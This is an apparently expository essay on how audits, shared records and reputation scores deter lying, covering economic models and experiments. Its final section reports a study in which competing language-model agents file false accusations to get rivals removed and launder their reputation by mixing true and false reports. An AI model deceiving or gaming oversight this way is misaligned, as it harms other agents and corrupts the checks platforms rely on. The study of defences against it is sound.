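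In the long run, three quarters of agents are in the second group, so three quarters of reports are true, although the auditor checks only 7.5 per cent of all reports. Unlike in Harrington's scheme, agents with a recent entry face fewer audits than the others. Because they are rarely audited, they stay in the second group longer, and they report truthfully there to avoid the third group, which nobody enters if the scheme works as planned.

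That depends on accurate audits. Cason and Gangadharan point out that if audits sometimes fault honest people, everyone ends up in the third group and the auditor has to check every report. In the example, if audits wrongly fail 2 per cent of true reports, an agent in the second group that never lies still reaches the third after about 1,300 episodes on average.

The two-list scheme tolerates mistakes much better, because wrongly failing an audit only delays an agent's return. With the original numbers, listed agents would do best to tell the truth even if audits wrongly failed half of all true reports. Harford's *Measurement error and state-dependent pollution control enforcement* (1991) analyses a two-group model in which such errors affect both fines and moves between groups.

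### Rising fines and longer audits

An auditor can fine marked agents more heavily instead of checking them more often. Suppose it checks one in five of each agent's reports, and the fine is 40 for a first exposed lie and 200 for each later one. A lie would usually gain the agent 10, but in one episode out of five, at random, it would gain 30.

A marked agent faces an expected fine of 40 and never lies. A clean agent faces an expected fine of only 8, so either kind of lie would pay if the present episode were all that mattered. But an entry would end its chances of profiting from later lies. If the clean agent lies only when the gain is 30, the value V of its position satisfies

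V = 0.2 × (22 + 0.95 × 0.8V) + 0.8 × 0.95V,

which gives V = 50. A small lie then earns 2 after the expected fine but costs 0.95 × 0.2 × 50, or 9.5, in lost opportunities. The agent is therefore honest about small matters and saves its cheap first offence for a large one.

The rise in the fine deters a first lie only because the agent expects better opportunities to lie later. If the gain were always 10, the agent would have no reason to wait and would lie until an audit caught it. A fine of 200 from the start would deter every lie in the example. The lower first fine makes more sense if audits can be wrong, because it limits what an honest agent loses from one mistaken audit.

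An auditor who detects a lie can also check earlier reports. Cason and Gangadharan describe a study by Alm and colleagues (1993) that compared this rule with one under which detection led to audits of later years. Compliance was lower when the extra audits covered later years, because people could cheat until an audit caught them and then report honestly for the two years in which they expected further checks. Reporting honestly after being caught did not protect them from audits of earlier years.

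In the two-list example, checking reports at an even rate of 8.6 per cent deterred nobody. If each of those audits also covered the agent's ten previous reports, the expected discounted fine for a lie would be 10.3, and nobody would lie. Auditing past reports saves little work if most of the work is checking individual reports. It is also impossible where the evidence disappears, as with a factory's past emissions.

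### How people respond to the lists

Cason and Gangadharan tested Harrington's scheme on 114 students at Purdue University. In each period, a participant either paid to comply with a regulation or violated it. In the lenient group, the chance of an inspection was 20 per cent and the fine was 50 experimental dollars. In the strict group, the chance was 50 per cent and the fine was 300 experimental dollars. After each period, there was a 90 per cent chance of another, which makes the discount factor 0.9.

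The experimenters varied the cost of compliance and the chance that a participant in the strict group would return to the lenient one after passing an inspection. According to the formula above, people in the strict group should comply at costs up to 172.5 if that chance is 10 per cent, and up to 352.5 if it is 90. The table shows the share of strict-group decisions that were violations, with the predicted share in brackets.

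| Chance of return after a passed inspection | Cost 100 | Cost 200 | Cost 375 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22% (0%) | 49% (100%) | 81% (100%) |
| 90% | 18% (0%) | 37% (0%) | 64% (100%) |

The column for a cost of 200 is the clearest test of leverage, since the expected fine was only 150. A better chance of return should have changed everyone's behaviour, but it reduced violations by just 12 percentage points, or 18 points in the later rounds, when participants had more experience. At a cost of 375, a better chance of return should have made no difference, but it still reduced violations. In the lenient group, participants violated the rule 73 to 93 per cent of the time, although the model predicted that they always would.

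Every participant violated the rule at least a third of the time and complied at least 15 per cent of the time, so they did not divide into honest people and habitual cheats. Cason and Gangadharan explain the results with a model in which people make mistakes, but make fewer when mistakes cost more. Risk aversion did not help explain the choices. An auditor who sets the chance of return as low as the theory allows therefore takes a considerable risk, because listed agents then gain almost as much from lying as from telling the truth, and many will lie.

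Cason and Gangadharan's instructions referred openly to violations and fines, but this wording probably mattered little. Clark and colleagues (2004) used neutral labels in a similar experiment and found compliance of 12 per cent in the lenient group and 75 per cent in the strict one, compared with 11 and 63 per cent in Cason and Gangadharan's experiment.

Field studies are harder to interpret because nobody knows how often uninspected firms break the rules. Cason and Gangadharan cite Helland (1998), who found that American pulp and paper mills faced more frequent inspections for one or two quarters after an inspector found a violation. They also cite Eckert (2004), whose data on Canadian petroleum storage sites fit Harrington's model, though inspections had only a small effect on later violations. Both studies concern pollution rules rather than false reports.

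Some of the compliance that Harrington wanted to explain may have another cause. *Regulatory dealing* proposes that the agency tolerates violations in some settings in exchange for better compliance in others. A firm would then comply to keep that tolerance, and the many unpunished violations would be part of the bargain.

### An auditor who decides case by case

Harrington's auditor has to follow its rule even when its checks look pointless. In the two-list example, every audit of a listed agent confirms a true report, while every audit of a clean agent exposes a lie. An auditor judged by how many lies it found would want to move its checks to the clean list, and listed agents would then lose their reason to be honest.

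In *Mutual Reputation and Trust in a Repeated Sender–Receiver Game*, Lukyanov (2025) studies a receiver who decides each round whether a check is worth its cost. Everyone can see whether she checks, but only a check reveals whether the sender lied. The sender may be a type that never lies, and the receiver may be a type that always checks, so the sender has a reputation for honesty and the receiver has one for vigilance. If she skips a single check, the sender knows that she is not the vigilant type.

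In the equilibrium that Lukyanov describes, the receiver checks when the sender's reputation for honesty is low, and the sender lies when the receiver's reputation for vigilance is low. Each passed check improves the sender's reputation and makes another check less worthwhile to the receiver, who gradually checks less often. A new sender faces the closest scrutiny and has to earn fewer checks, whereas an agent enters a watch list only after a lie.

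A detected lie either ends the relationship or starts a punishment of T periods, during which the receiver checks every report. Let p be the chance of a check, V the value of the sender's position after he passes one, and P the value of his position at the start of a punishment. He is indifferent between lying and telling the truth when

g = d · p · (V − P).

The left side is the gain from the lie, and the right side is the discounted loss from going into punishment instead of passing the check. The outcome without a check does not appear because it is the same whether or not he lied. If detection ends the relationship, P is zero.

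Suppose that trust would let the sender gain g in every later episode, so that V is g/(1 − d). This is the most he could hope for. If detection ends the relationship, the necessary chance of a check is then (1 − d)/d, or 5.3 per cent at a discount factor of 0.95. The deterrence condition gives the same figure when a marked agent loses g in every later episode. If the sender instead returns to the same position after the punishment, P is dᵀ × V, and the receiver has to check more often:

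| Consequence of a detected lie | Chance of a check that makes the sender indifferent |
|---|---|
| 5 periods of punishment | 23.3% |
| 10 periods | 13.1% |
| 20 periods | 8.2% |
| End of the relationship | 5.3% |

Lukyanov claims that a finite punishment can reproduce the same cutoffs for checking and lying as ending the relationship. The argument is doubtful because his condition for the case where the relationship ends subtracts the value of carrying on after an unchecked report, a term that does not follow from his own equation for the sender's value. If that term is replaced with zero, a finite punishment always leaves the sender better off than ending the relationship does, so it needs more checks, other things being equal. The difference is small if the punishment is long. The sender's reputation for honesty also returns to its earlier level after the punishment, even though the audit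 proved that he is not the honest type.

Lukyanov predicts that detected lies will cluster after bursts of inspection. If half of senders are strategic and they lie in 40 per cent of episodes, raising the audit rate from 10 to 30 per cent raises the share of episodes with a new entry from 2 to 6 per cent. A sudden rise in entries may therefore reflect more audits, even if senders lie no more often than before.

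In September 2026, Lukyanov replaced this model in a revision titled *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap*. The revision drops finite punishments, so that detection always ends the relationship, and examines what a firm learns when no audit takes place. The inspector is either functioning, and can audit more often by making more effort, or constrained, and lacks the capacity for many audits. Each time no audit takes place, the firm thinks it more likely that the inspector is constrained.

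Suppose a constrained inspector audits in 5 per cent of periods and a functioning one in 30 to 60 per cent, depending on effort. An audit exposes a violation 90 per cent of the time. The firm gains 10 from an undetected violation and loses 10 from one that an audit exposes, and the discount factor is 0.95. The firm initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the inspector is constrained. By one of Lukyanov's bounds, the firm does best to violate the rules once it puts the chance of an audit below 9.8 per cent, even though detection would end the relationship.

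Fifteen missed audits in a row are enough to bring the firm to that point, whatever effort it expects from a functioning inspector. If it is sure that a functioning inspector would make the maximum effort, six are enough. The chance that the inspector is constrained is then about 95 per cent, and the expected audit rate is 7.6 per cent.

Lukyanov calls the result a capacity trap. Under further conditions, a functioning inspector makes the greatest possible effort because violations are now likely, but the firm still violates the rules because it doubts that an audit will happen. A single audit can break the pattern, even if it finds nothing, because it shows that the inspector can act.

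The two-list scheme has the same weakness if agents have to learn the audit rates from experience. An auditor may announce that it checks 30 per cent of listed agents' reports, but an agent that goes twenty episodes without a check has good reason to doubt it. At the announced rate, this would happen less than one time in a thousand. If the agent concludes that the true rate is 5 per cent, it will also expect to wait much longer for the passed audit that would take it off the list, and the chance of getting off will be worth too little to keep it honest.

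## Records shared among strangers

In the last section, an auditor could check or fine a marked agent. A travelling merchant who cheats a customer and leaves town may escape any punishment, and may never meet that customer again. A shared record can still deter him, as repeated dealings with the same customer would, if his next customer knows what he did to the last one.

The receivers in Pei's game see the whole record automatically and lose nothing by acting on it. Among strangers, the victim usually has to report the lie, and the liar's next partner has to consult the record and then refuse to deal with him. Each of these steps may be more trouble than it is worth to the person who takes it, since much of the benefit goes to people the liar would otherwise have cheated later. This problem arises even if the partner can easily do without the liar, unlike the politician with one well-informed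 official.

In theory, a small community can sometimes stay honest without a record. Kandori (1992) described a "contagious" strategy, in which anyone who has cheated or met a cheat goes on to cheat every later partner. One lie sets off cheating that spreads until it reaches the liar, and fear of this can keep everyone honest. Duffy, Xie and Lee (2011), in *Social Norms, Information and Trust among Strangers*, summarize two weaknesses that Kandori pointed out. The threat works in a large population only if the payoffs are extreme, and a single lie ends honest dealing for good. They add that Ellison (1994) reduced both problems by letting the players use a public random signal to end the cheating.

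### The law merchant

In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) model medieval merchants who trade far from home. Each trade is a prisoner's dilemma in which two honest merchants earn 1 each and two cheats earn nothing. A merchant who cheats an honest partner earns α, which is more than 1, and the partner loses β. No two merchants meet twice, and nothing a merchant does can affect his later partners' behaviour, even indirectly. Without a record, they therefore cheat in every trade.

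The model adds a judge, called the law merchant, who also keeps the record. He can award damages but cannot make anyone pay them. Suppose that α is 3, β is 2 and the discount factor is 0.9, and that half of any payment is lost before it reaches the victim, perhaps because the cheat has to sell goods in a hurry to raise the money. Each trade has up to six steps.

1. Query. Each merchant can pay 0.2 to ask the judge whether his partner has an unpaid judgment on record. Both merchants then know who has asked and what the answers were.
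2. Trade. If both have asked and neither has an entry, they trade honestly. Otherwise both cheat, which Milgrom and colleagues also interpret as a refusal to trade.
3. Appeal. A merchant whose partner cheated him can appeal to the judge for 0.5, but only if he made a query before the trade.
4. Judgment. The judge always discovers the truth. If the merchant who appealed was honest and his partner cheated, the judge awards him damages of 1.5.
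5. Payment. The cheat can pay, which costs him 3, or refuse.
6. Entry. The judge permanently records any judgment that the cheat has not paid.

A merchant therefore gets an entry for refusing to pay damages, and a cheat who pays stays clean.

Merchants follow these rules because a clean record is worth more to them than the damages for cheating. A clean merchant earns 1 from each future trade and spends 0.2 on the query, so at a discount factor of 0.9 his future trades are worth 0.8 × 9, or 7.2. A marked merchant earns nothing, so a cheat would rather pay 3 than accept an entry on his record. The victim expects to be paid, so he spends 0.5 on an appeal to collect 1.5. Cheating brings in an extra 2 but costs 3 in damages, so nobody cheats.

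Let Q be the cost of a query, d the discount factor, and F the full cost of the damages to the cheat. The system works if

(1 − Q) · d/(1 − d) ≥ F ≥ α − 1,

and if the part of F that reaches the victim at least covers his appeal. The left side is the discounted loss from a permanent entry, as in the deterrence condition, with D equal to 1 − Q. Damages must be high enough to deter cheating and make an appeal worthwhile, but low enough that the cheat prefers to pay. In the example, F can be anything from 2 to 7.2. If the discount factor were below 0.71, no award would work.

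Milgrom and colleagues show that the system can work under much worse conditions. In one of their examples, cheating pays seven times as much as honest trade, a query costs a third of the profit from an honest trade, an appeal costs three times that profit, and half of any payment is lost. A discount factor of 0.9 is still just high enough for the system to work.

When everyone follows the rules, nobody appeals or pays damages, so the judge's ledger stays empty. Merchants still pay to query it before every trade.

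### Getting people to consult the record

Suppose instead that queries were optional and the right to appeal did not depend on them. If everyone else followed the rules, a merchant would pay 0.2 for a query and learn only that his partner had a clean record, which he already expected. His later partners would never find out whether he had asked, so he would skip the query, and so would everyone else. If nobody consulted the ledger, a cheat would lose nothing by having an entry in it. Cheats would then refuse to pay damages, victims would stop appealing, and honest trade would end.

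The rule that only merchants who have made a query can appeal prevents this. If a merchant skips the query, his partner can cheat him safely. Both know this before they trade, so both cheat. Skipping the query therefore saves 0.2 but loses a trade worth 1. In effect, the judge sells each merchant legal protection, which the merchant wants for himself, together with a check on his partner that mainly benefits other merchants. The fees also pay the judge when there are no disputes.

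The rule also protects merchants who refuse to deal with a marked partner. A marked merchant has no reason to pay for a query, since nobody will trade honestly with him anyway, and he cannot appeal without one. Refusing him therefore never leads to a judgment. The merchant who refuses also loses nothing in the trade itself, because the best response to a partner who cheats is to cheat as well.

The judge could abuse the record by threatening to report a false entry against a merchant with a clean record who refuses to pay a bribe. Milgrom and colleagues show that merchants can resist such threats if they expect that anyone who pays once will face the same demand in every later trade. In the example, a merchant who paid would have no future profits to protect, so he would cheat his present partner and earn 2.8 minus the bribe. If he refuses, he loses one trade but keeps future trades worth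 7.2. The judge would gain nothing from the threat and would lose a fee. It may be harder to stop him from taking money to hide a real entry, since he and the merchant would both gain.

Milgrom and colleagues based the model partly on the Champagne fairs, a centre of European trade in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. In their account, merchants there did not have to check on each other before every deal, because the fairs controlled who could enter and a merchant's presence showed that he had paid any judgments against him. Historians dispute this. Naked Capitalism's *Medieval Champagne Fairs Lessons for Development* (2015) objects that the fairs had no private judges and relied on public institutions, including a dedicated law court. Kadens, in *The Medieval Law Merchant*, calls the broader story of a separate medieval merchant law a myth. The fairs are therefore doubtful evidence that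 such a system existed, although the model shows how one could work.

### The punisher's problem

The law merchant investigates each complaint and decides who was at fault, but many records show only what people did. In one game, everyone has one chance per episode to help somebody else. The helper loses 1 point and the recipient gains 3. Partners never meet again, so nobody can return a favour directly. Helping can still benefit the helper if people help those who have helped others, which is known as indirect reciprocity.

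Nowak and Sigmund (1998) proposed a simple rule called image scoring. A person's score goes up when he helps and down when he refuses, and others help him only if his score is high enough. In a simplified version, people refuse to help anyone who refused in the previous episode. Suppose Ann refuses for no good reason. Ben follows the rule and refuses Ann. Cara sees only that Ben refused somebody, so she refuses Ben, and the next person refuses her.

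Ben saves 1 by refusing Ann but loses 3 in the next episode, which is worth 2.7 at a discount factor of 0.9, so he would do better to help her. Leimar and Hammerstein (2001) objected that people who care about their own scores have no reason to act on anybody else's. If everyone reasons as Ben does, nobody refuses Ann and her entry has no consequence.

One solution is to make the record of a refusal depend on who was refused. Suppose everyone begins in good standing, loses it only by refusing someone else in good standing, and regains it by helping. Ben can now save 1 by refusing Ann and still keep his good standing. Kandori and, later, Okuno-Fujiwara and Postlewaite (1995) showed that labels of this kind, which depend on both a person's action and the partner's label, can support cooperation among patient strangers.

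Milgrom and colleagues use the same idea in a version of their model without a judge, in which everybody already knows how others have behaved. A merchant who cheats has to be honest in his next trade while his partner cheats him, and can then return to normal trade. The partner keeps his good standing when he does this, and would lose it if he failed to punish the cheat. With the earlier payoffs, a merchant gains 2 by cheating, then loses 2 in the next trade instead of earning 1. He is deterred if 2 is no more than 3d, which requires a discount factor d of at least two thirds. A cheat will accept his punishment under the same condition, because otherwise he would face it again in the next trade.

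A first-order record shows only a person's own actions, while a higher-order record also takes account of the partner's standing. This extra information can be hard to get. To judge Ben's refusal, Cara needs to know that Ann was in bad standing at the time, which depends on whom Ann had refused, and so on. Milgrom and colleagues cite a result by Kandori that players in the repeated prisoner's dilemma need at least two periods of each partner's history to sustain honesty. A label spares readers this search, but somebody has to update it correctly after every encounter. If Ann's entry reaches the ledger late, Ben's justified refusal will look unjustified.

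A record keeper's occasional mistakes do not necessarily stop people from punishing. In the helping game, Ben saves 1 by refusing Ann but loses 2.7 if the record keeper wrongly blames him for it. He should still refuse her as long as the chance of wrongful blame is below about 37 per cent.

### When a record of actions is enough

A first-order record can deter cheating if the payoffs are right. Take a prisoner's dilemma in which two honest players earn 1 each and two cheats earn nothing. Let g be the extra gain from cheating an honest partner, and l the loss from being honest with a cheat. Let X be the discounted payoff a player loses in later episodes because of an entry on their record. The record cannot distinguish cheating a clean partner from refusing a marked one, so a clean player who does either loses X.

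He will be honest with clean partners only if X is at least g, and he will refuse marked ones only if X is at most l. An entry can therefore deter cheating without also deterring punishment only if

g ≤ X ≤ l.

If l is greater than g, a range of values for X will work. Economists call such a prisoner's dilemma strictly supermodular. In the helping game, refusing saves 1 whoever the partner is, so g and l are equal and X would have to be exactly 1. In the merchant example, g and l are also equal, at 2. If g is greater than l, any entry harmful enough to deter cheating also makes people cooperate with cheats.

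According to *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (2024), Takahashi (2010) showed that when nobody can erase entries from first-order records, grim triggers can sustain some cooperation if and only if the game is strictly supermodular. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2021) showed the same for strict equilibria, in which each player would do worse with any other strategy. The 2024 paper reaches a different conclusion for players who can erase entries.

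Equilibria that are not strict can avoid the condition by making players exactly indifferent between honesty and cheating, so that they are willing to choose according to their partner's record. But a small change can upset this indifference. In *Observations on Cooperation*, Heller and Mohlin (2017) let players see a few of a partner's past actions and add a small share of people committed to a particular way of behaving. These people destabilize the mechanisms proposed in earlier work, but Heller and Mohlin construct another combination of strategies that can sustain cooperation despite them.

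To apply the condition to misreports, imagine two grain dealers from different towns who exchange stock figures before a market. The record shows only whether a dealer gave true figures. If both give true figures, each earns 1. A dealer who gives false figures to an honest one earns 3, so g is 2. The honest dealer loses 5, because he buys badly and has told a competitor how much grain he has. If neither gives true figures, they ignore each other and earn nothing.

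A clean dealer who meets a known liar can protect himself by disregarding the liar's figures and withholding his own. His record will then show a failure to give true figures, the same entry he would get for lying to an honest dealer. If an entry loses him 4, he will accept it to avoid losing 5 by giving a liar true figures, but he will not lie to a clean dealer to gain 2. If honesty towards a liar lost him only 1, he would give the liar true figures to keep his record clean, and the liar would go unpunished.

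Dealers can also be too patient to punish liars here. Suppose that marked dealers never exchange true figures with anyone again. At a discount factor of 0.9, a dealer who gets an entry then loses 9, so a clean dealer would rather lose 5 to a liar than get an entry. The arrangement works only at discount factors between about 0.67 and 0.83. More patient dealers would need a milder penalty. At 0.9, for example, it would be enough to cancel all entries with a probability of between about 8 and 25 per cent in each episode.

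Refusing to deal with a liar harms the punisher's own record only when people are both readers and subjects of the same record, and that record counts a refusal as an offence. In Pei's game, a receiver ignores a liar's advice without making any report herself, so a ledger of misreports contains nothing about her. A first-order record of the adviser's lies is enough in that case.

Experiments on prisoner's dilemmas with changing partners give mixed results. Duffy and colleagues describe one by Duffy and Ochs (2009) in which participants cooperated less as they gained experience, even when they had some information about their partners' earlier choices. In another, by Camera and Casari (2009), participants cooperated much more when they could monitor others' choices.

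### A market with feedback

A record might deter sellers from cheating as well as a continuing relationship would, since losing future sales hurts a seller equally whichever buyers refuse him. In *How Effective Are Electronic Reputation Mechanisms?*, Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2004) tested this with 144 students at Penn State University. In each of 30 rounds, a buyer and a seller started with 35 cents each. The buyer could keep her money or order an item. If the seller shipped it, both ended up with 50 cents. If he kept her money and sent nothing, he ended up with 70 cents and she had none. Ordering therefore paid only if the chance of shipment was above 70 per cent.

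In the strangers market, buyers met a new seller each time and knew nothing about that seller's past. The feedback market used the same pairings, but buyers saw all of the seller's past shipping decisions. In the partners market, the same two people traded with each other throughout. Participants in all three markets alternated between buying and selling and knew when the last round would be.

| | Strangers | Feedback | Partners |
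|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who placed an order | 37% | 56% | 83% |
| Buyers who placed an order with a seller who had no history | 65% | 77% | 93% |

The feedback market produced 2.8 times as many completed trades as the strangers market, and the partners market produced 1.8 times as many as the feedback market. Buyers in the feedback market responded to the record, ordering 65 per cent of the time if the seller had shipped his last order and 33 per cent of the time if he had not. Trade collapsed in the last two rounds of both the feedback and partners markets, which suggests that most sellers had been honest for the sake of future sales. A few sellers still shipped in the final rounds, when they had nothing to gain by it.

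Bolton and colleagues attribute the gap between the feedback and partners markets to who benefits from the information an order produces. Buyers in the feedback market got back an average of 40 cents when they ordered from a seller who had shipped his last order, 17 cents from one who had not, and 31 cents from one with no history. A buyer who didn't order kept 35 cents, so trying an unknown seller cost her 4 cents on average, and what she learned helped only the buyers who met him later. A buyer in the partners market could use that information herself, and she got back an average of 40 cents on her first order.

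Sellers' honesty also benefited other sellers. When buyers in the feedback market met a seller who had shipped his last order, they ordered 67 per cent of the time if their own last order had arrived, but only 58 per cent if it had not. A dishonest seller lost some of his own future business and also damaged other sellers' business. Only his own loss counts towards D in the deterrence condition, whereas with a fixed partner he bears the whole loss.

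The experiment may overestimate how well such records work in practice. The computer recorded every decision accurately, and sellers could not escape their history by taking a new name. Real markets rely on reports from buyers, who gain little by providing them. On the auction site eBay, 89 per cent of encounters were between people who traded with each other only once, and traders left feedback about half the time (Resnick and Zeckhauser 2002, cited by Bolton and colleagues).

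### When readers have to pay for the record

Buyers in the feedback market saw the record automatically, whereas Duffy and colleagues studied what happens when readers have to pay to see it. Their participants played in groups of three investors and three trustees, with new random pairs in each period. An investor could keep 35 points or entrust them to the trustee, who then either returned 45 points and kept 55, or kept all 100. After each period there was an 80 per cent chance of another.

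Only trustees had a record, so an investor could refuse a dishonest trustee without harming her own reputation. If investors see the full record, they can trust only those who have always returned the money. If they do, an honest trustee expects 55 points per period over an average of five periods, or 275 in total, compared with 100 if he cheats immediately.

A record of only the last decision is less effective in theory, because a trustee who has cheated can look honest again by returning the money once. In the experiment, its effect depended on whether participants had it first or second. When they started without any record and later saw each trustee's last decision, the share of encounters in which the investor trusted and the trustee returned the money rose from 30 to 61 per cent. When they had this information first and then lost it, the share hardly changed, going from 35 to 38 per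 cent.

The full record had a more consistent effect. Six groups played both without a record and with a free one, in different orders. They then played with a record that cost investors 2 points per look. Trustees did not know whether their investor had paid. The table shows the share of encounters in which the investor trusted and the trustee returned the money.

| | No record | Free record | Record for 2 points |
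|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that started without a record | 43% | 79% | 80% |
| Groups that started with a free record | 26% | 77% | 50% |

Kandori's contagious strategy could in theory have produced complete honesty without a record, but participants did not follow it. Trustees who had met a distrustful investor but had not themselves cheated first still returned the money 67 per cent of the time when trusted. Behaviour was also much the same in separate groups that knew each game would last exactly five periods, where the contagious threat should have had no effect.

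When investors have to pay to consult the record, in theory some will pay and some trustees will cheat. If every trustee were honest, no investor would have a reason to pay. In the best such equilibrium, investors who do not pay trust everyone. Consulting the record saves an investor 35 points whenever it stops her from trusting a cheat, so it is worth 2 points if 5.7 per cent of trustees cheat. A trustee who always cheats earns 100 points in the first period and another 100 in each later period when the investor has not paid. If investors pay 56 per cent of the time, this averages 275 points in total, the same as an honest trustee earns.

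Investors paid to see the record only 24 per cent of the time, but trustees still returned the money in 88 per cent of cases, not significantly less than the predicted 94 per cent. In one group, investors consulted the record about 1 per cent of the time and trustees were honest 99 per cent of the time. But honest trustees were not always trusted. In another group, trustees returned the money 84 per cent of the time, more than the 78 per cent needed to make trusting them worthwhile, yet investors who had not paid trusted them only 16 per cent of the time.

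Duffy and colleagues conclude that making the record available had, on its own, large benefits for investors who did not pay for it. They found no significant difference in overall trust and honesty between the free and the costly record. However, the comparison had only six groups and could easily have missed a real difference. In the groups that started with a free record, charging for it coincided with a drop in trust and honesty from 77 to 50 per cent.

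It is also unclear how long trustees would have stayed honest. Given how often investors, on average, paid for the record and trusted, a trustee who always cheated would have earned about 320 points per game, compared with about 230 for one who was always honest. This assumes that investors who paid trusted only trustees with a clean record. Trustees could not see how rarely investors consulted the record, so they may have overestimated the risk of cheating. Some may have preferred to be honest. If trustees were honest mainly because they feared the record, learning how few investors paid for it would have given them good reason to start cheating.

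## How entries are scored, forgotten, erased and escaped

Many ledgers omit old conduct. Duffy and colleagues gave some investors a record of only the trustee's last decision. Pei (2024), in *Reputation Effects under Short Memories*, gives the example of online marketplaces that show how many good and bad reviews a merchant received in the last two weeks or the last few months.

Expiry weakens the threat of an entry. It also means that readers can't tell from a clean record alone whether an agent has never lied or the entry for its last lie has expired.

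### Rebuilding trust in order to exploit it

Liu and Skrzypacz (2014), in *Limited records and reputation bubbles*, study a market in which new customers see only the last few periods of a long-lived player's conduct. They find that customers gradually start to trust a player who has exploited earlier customers, even while his record still proves he is an opportunist.

For example, suppose the ledger covers an agent's last three reports and an auditor checks every one. A fifth of agents are honest by nature and the rest are strategic. Each reader stakes an amount between 0 and 1 on the agent's next report, and her best stake equals the probability that the report is true. If the stake is s, a strategic agent earns s by telling the truth and 2s by lying. Its discount factor is 0.9, and readers cannot tell how long it has been reporting.

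| Latest lie on the record | Reader's stake | Chance that a strategic agent tells the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Last report | 0.37 | 37% |
| Two reports ago | 0.57 | 57% |
| Three reports ago | 0.69 | 69% |
| None | 0.75 | 0% |

A reader who sees a lie on the record knows that the agent is strategic. She still stakes something, because the agent has a reason to clear its record and another lie would restart the wait. The closer the old lie is to dropping off the record, the more the agent would lose by restarting the wait, and the more she can stake before lying becomes too tempting. Once the record is clean, the strategic agent looks honest and always lies. Over the whole cycle, strategic agents lie in 58 per cent of their reports.

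Liu and Skrzypacz call the rise in trust a reputation bubble. Customers who know exactly what they are dealing with help to inflate it, which harms later customers who do not know. In the example, only the most recent lie matters, so an agent that lied three times in a row is in the same position as one that lied once.

The cycle depends on the honest agents. Without them, nobody would trust an agent with a clean record, since strategic agents always lie when their record is clean. Strategic agents would then have no reason to clear their records, and nobody would trust them at any stage. In *Limited Records and Reputation*, an earlier version of the paper, Liu and Skrzypacz stress how differently players behave with and without doubt about the long-lived player's type.

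### When a short memory works

Pei's result is much more favourable to short records. In his main example, a seller receives orders for customized goods and can save money by sending standard ones. The buyer either keeps the whole order or returns part of it. Suppose the payoffs are as follows.

| | Buyer keeps the order | Buyer returns part |
|---|---|---|
| Seller customizes | Seller 0.8, buyer 1 | Seller −0.2, buyer 0.7 |
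| Seller sends standard goods | Seller 1, buyer −0.7 | Seller 0.3, buyer 0 |

A buyer does best to keep the order if she thinks the seller customizes at least 70 per cent of the time. She sees how often he customized in his last K orders, but not the sequence or how long he has been in business. There is a small chance that he is a committed type, who always customizes.

Pei proves that a patient seller can secure nearly 0.8 per order by always customizing, even if buyers remember only one order. This is because the seller gains less from cheating when buyers trust him. Sending standard goods saves him 0.2 if the buyer keeps them, but 0.5 if she returns part of the order, because standard goods are easier to resell. A seller with a bad record therefore has to give up 0.5 per order to clear it. If he finds that worthwhile, he won't spoil the clean record again to save 0.2. A strategic seller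 thus spoils a clean record at most once, so buyers who see a clean record can be almost certain that he will customize.

In the earlier example, by contrast, the agent gained more from lying when its record was clean (0.75) than just after a lie (0.37), so it did best to tell the truth while readers distrusted it and lie once they trusted it. This difference in payoffs separates Pei's result from the cycle in Liu and Skrzypacz.

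The seller might still find a plan that pays him better than always customizing and leaves buyers worse off. Pei shows that the seller customizes in almost all periods of every equilibrium if and only if K, the number of past orders buyers remember, is below some cutoff. When memories are longer, more buyers can punish a cheat, but each has less reason to. Suppose buyers remember four orders and the seller sends standard goods every fourth time. Every buyer then sees one standard order, which proves that the seller is not the committed type. But she doesn't know where he is in the cycle, so she puts the chance of customized goods at 75 per cent and keeps the order, and the seller goes on cheating. If buyers remembered three orders and he cheated every third time, that chance would be only 67 per cent, and they would return part of each order.

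Records that show only totals of a seller's past actions also help deter cheating. If buyers could see the order of those actions, they could work out when he was due to cheat and punish him only then. With only totals, they cannot time punishment so precisely, so a seller who has lost his reputation is punished in more situations.

The payoffs in Liu and Skrzypacz's model are usually more realistic for a ledger of lies, because a liar tends to gain more when the reader believes him. In Pei's earlier model, for example, the adviser gains nothing by lying to a receiver who ignores him. Pei's newer condition would fit a consultant who can resell a generic report after a client rejects it, but not a consultant whose report is tailored to that client. A register that shows only recent totals may therefore be effective for some kinds of work and produce cycles of lying in others.

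Both models let every reader see the most recent conduct. The thesis *Essays on reputation and repeated games* considers readers who hear about some past periods by chance and are less likely to hear about older ones. If memories fade quickly enough, the long-lived player always acts in its short-term interest. So ordinary word of mouth may be too patchy to deter anyone.

### Turning entries into a score

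A ledger can keep old entries and combine them with later conduct in a score. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) tests several ways of doing this. In its simulations, competing language-model agents can report one another for breaking the rules. If the platform accepts a report as true, it may remove the accused agent, so a false report can eliminate a rival.

The basic score estimates how likely an agent's accusations are to be valid. If checks have confirmed v of them and rejected f, the score is

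(2 + v) / (3 + v + f).

Each agent's score is a Beta-Binomial estimate that starts at 2/3, as if the agent had already made two valid accusations and one false one. Each accusation adds the accuser's score to a running total for the accused agent. When the total reaches 2/3, which takes only one accusation from a newcomer, a small language model checks the accused agent's conduct. The platform removes the agent if the check confirms a violation.

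An agent that makes one valid accusation for every two false ones ends up with a score near 1/3, but it can still trigger a check by accusing the same rival twice. Ye and Steinhardt describe this mixing of true and false reports as reputation laundering.

This kind of score also penalizes established agents less. Making one false accusation lowers a newcomer's score from 0.67 to 0.50, but an agent with 98 valid accusations drops only from 0.99 to 0.98.

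Counting each false accusation three times makes laundering harder. But the score of an agent whose accusations are false half the time still settles at 0.25, after which more lies at the same rate don't lower it. Ye and Steinhardt therefore increase the penalty with each false accusation, counting the first three times, the second six times, the third nine times, and so on. The table applies their formulas to two agents, one that is wrong half the time and one wrong once in twenty times.

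| Accusations so far | Share false | Equal weights | Triple weight | Escalating weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| 200 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 5% | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 200 | 5% | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.20 |

The escalating rule separates the two agents quickly, but any agent that makes occasional mistakes, or is hurt by the checker's mistakes, loses its influence if it reports for long enough, including the careful one. The simulations lasted only 15 rounds, too short for this to matter much. A platform that used the rule for years would probably have to let old errors expire.

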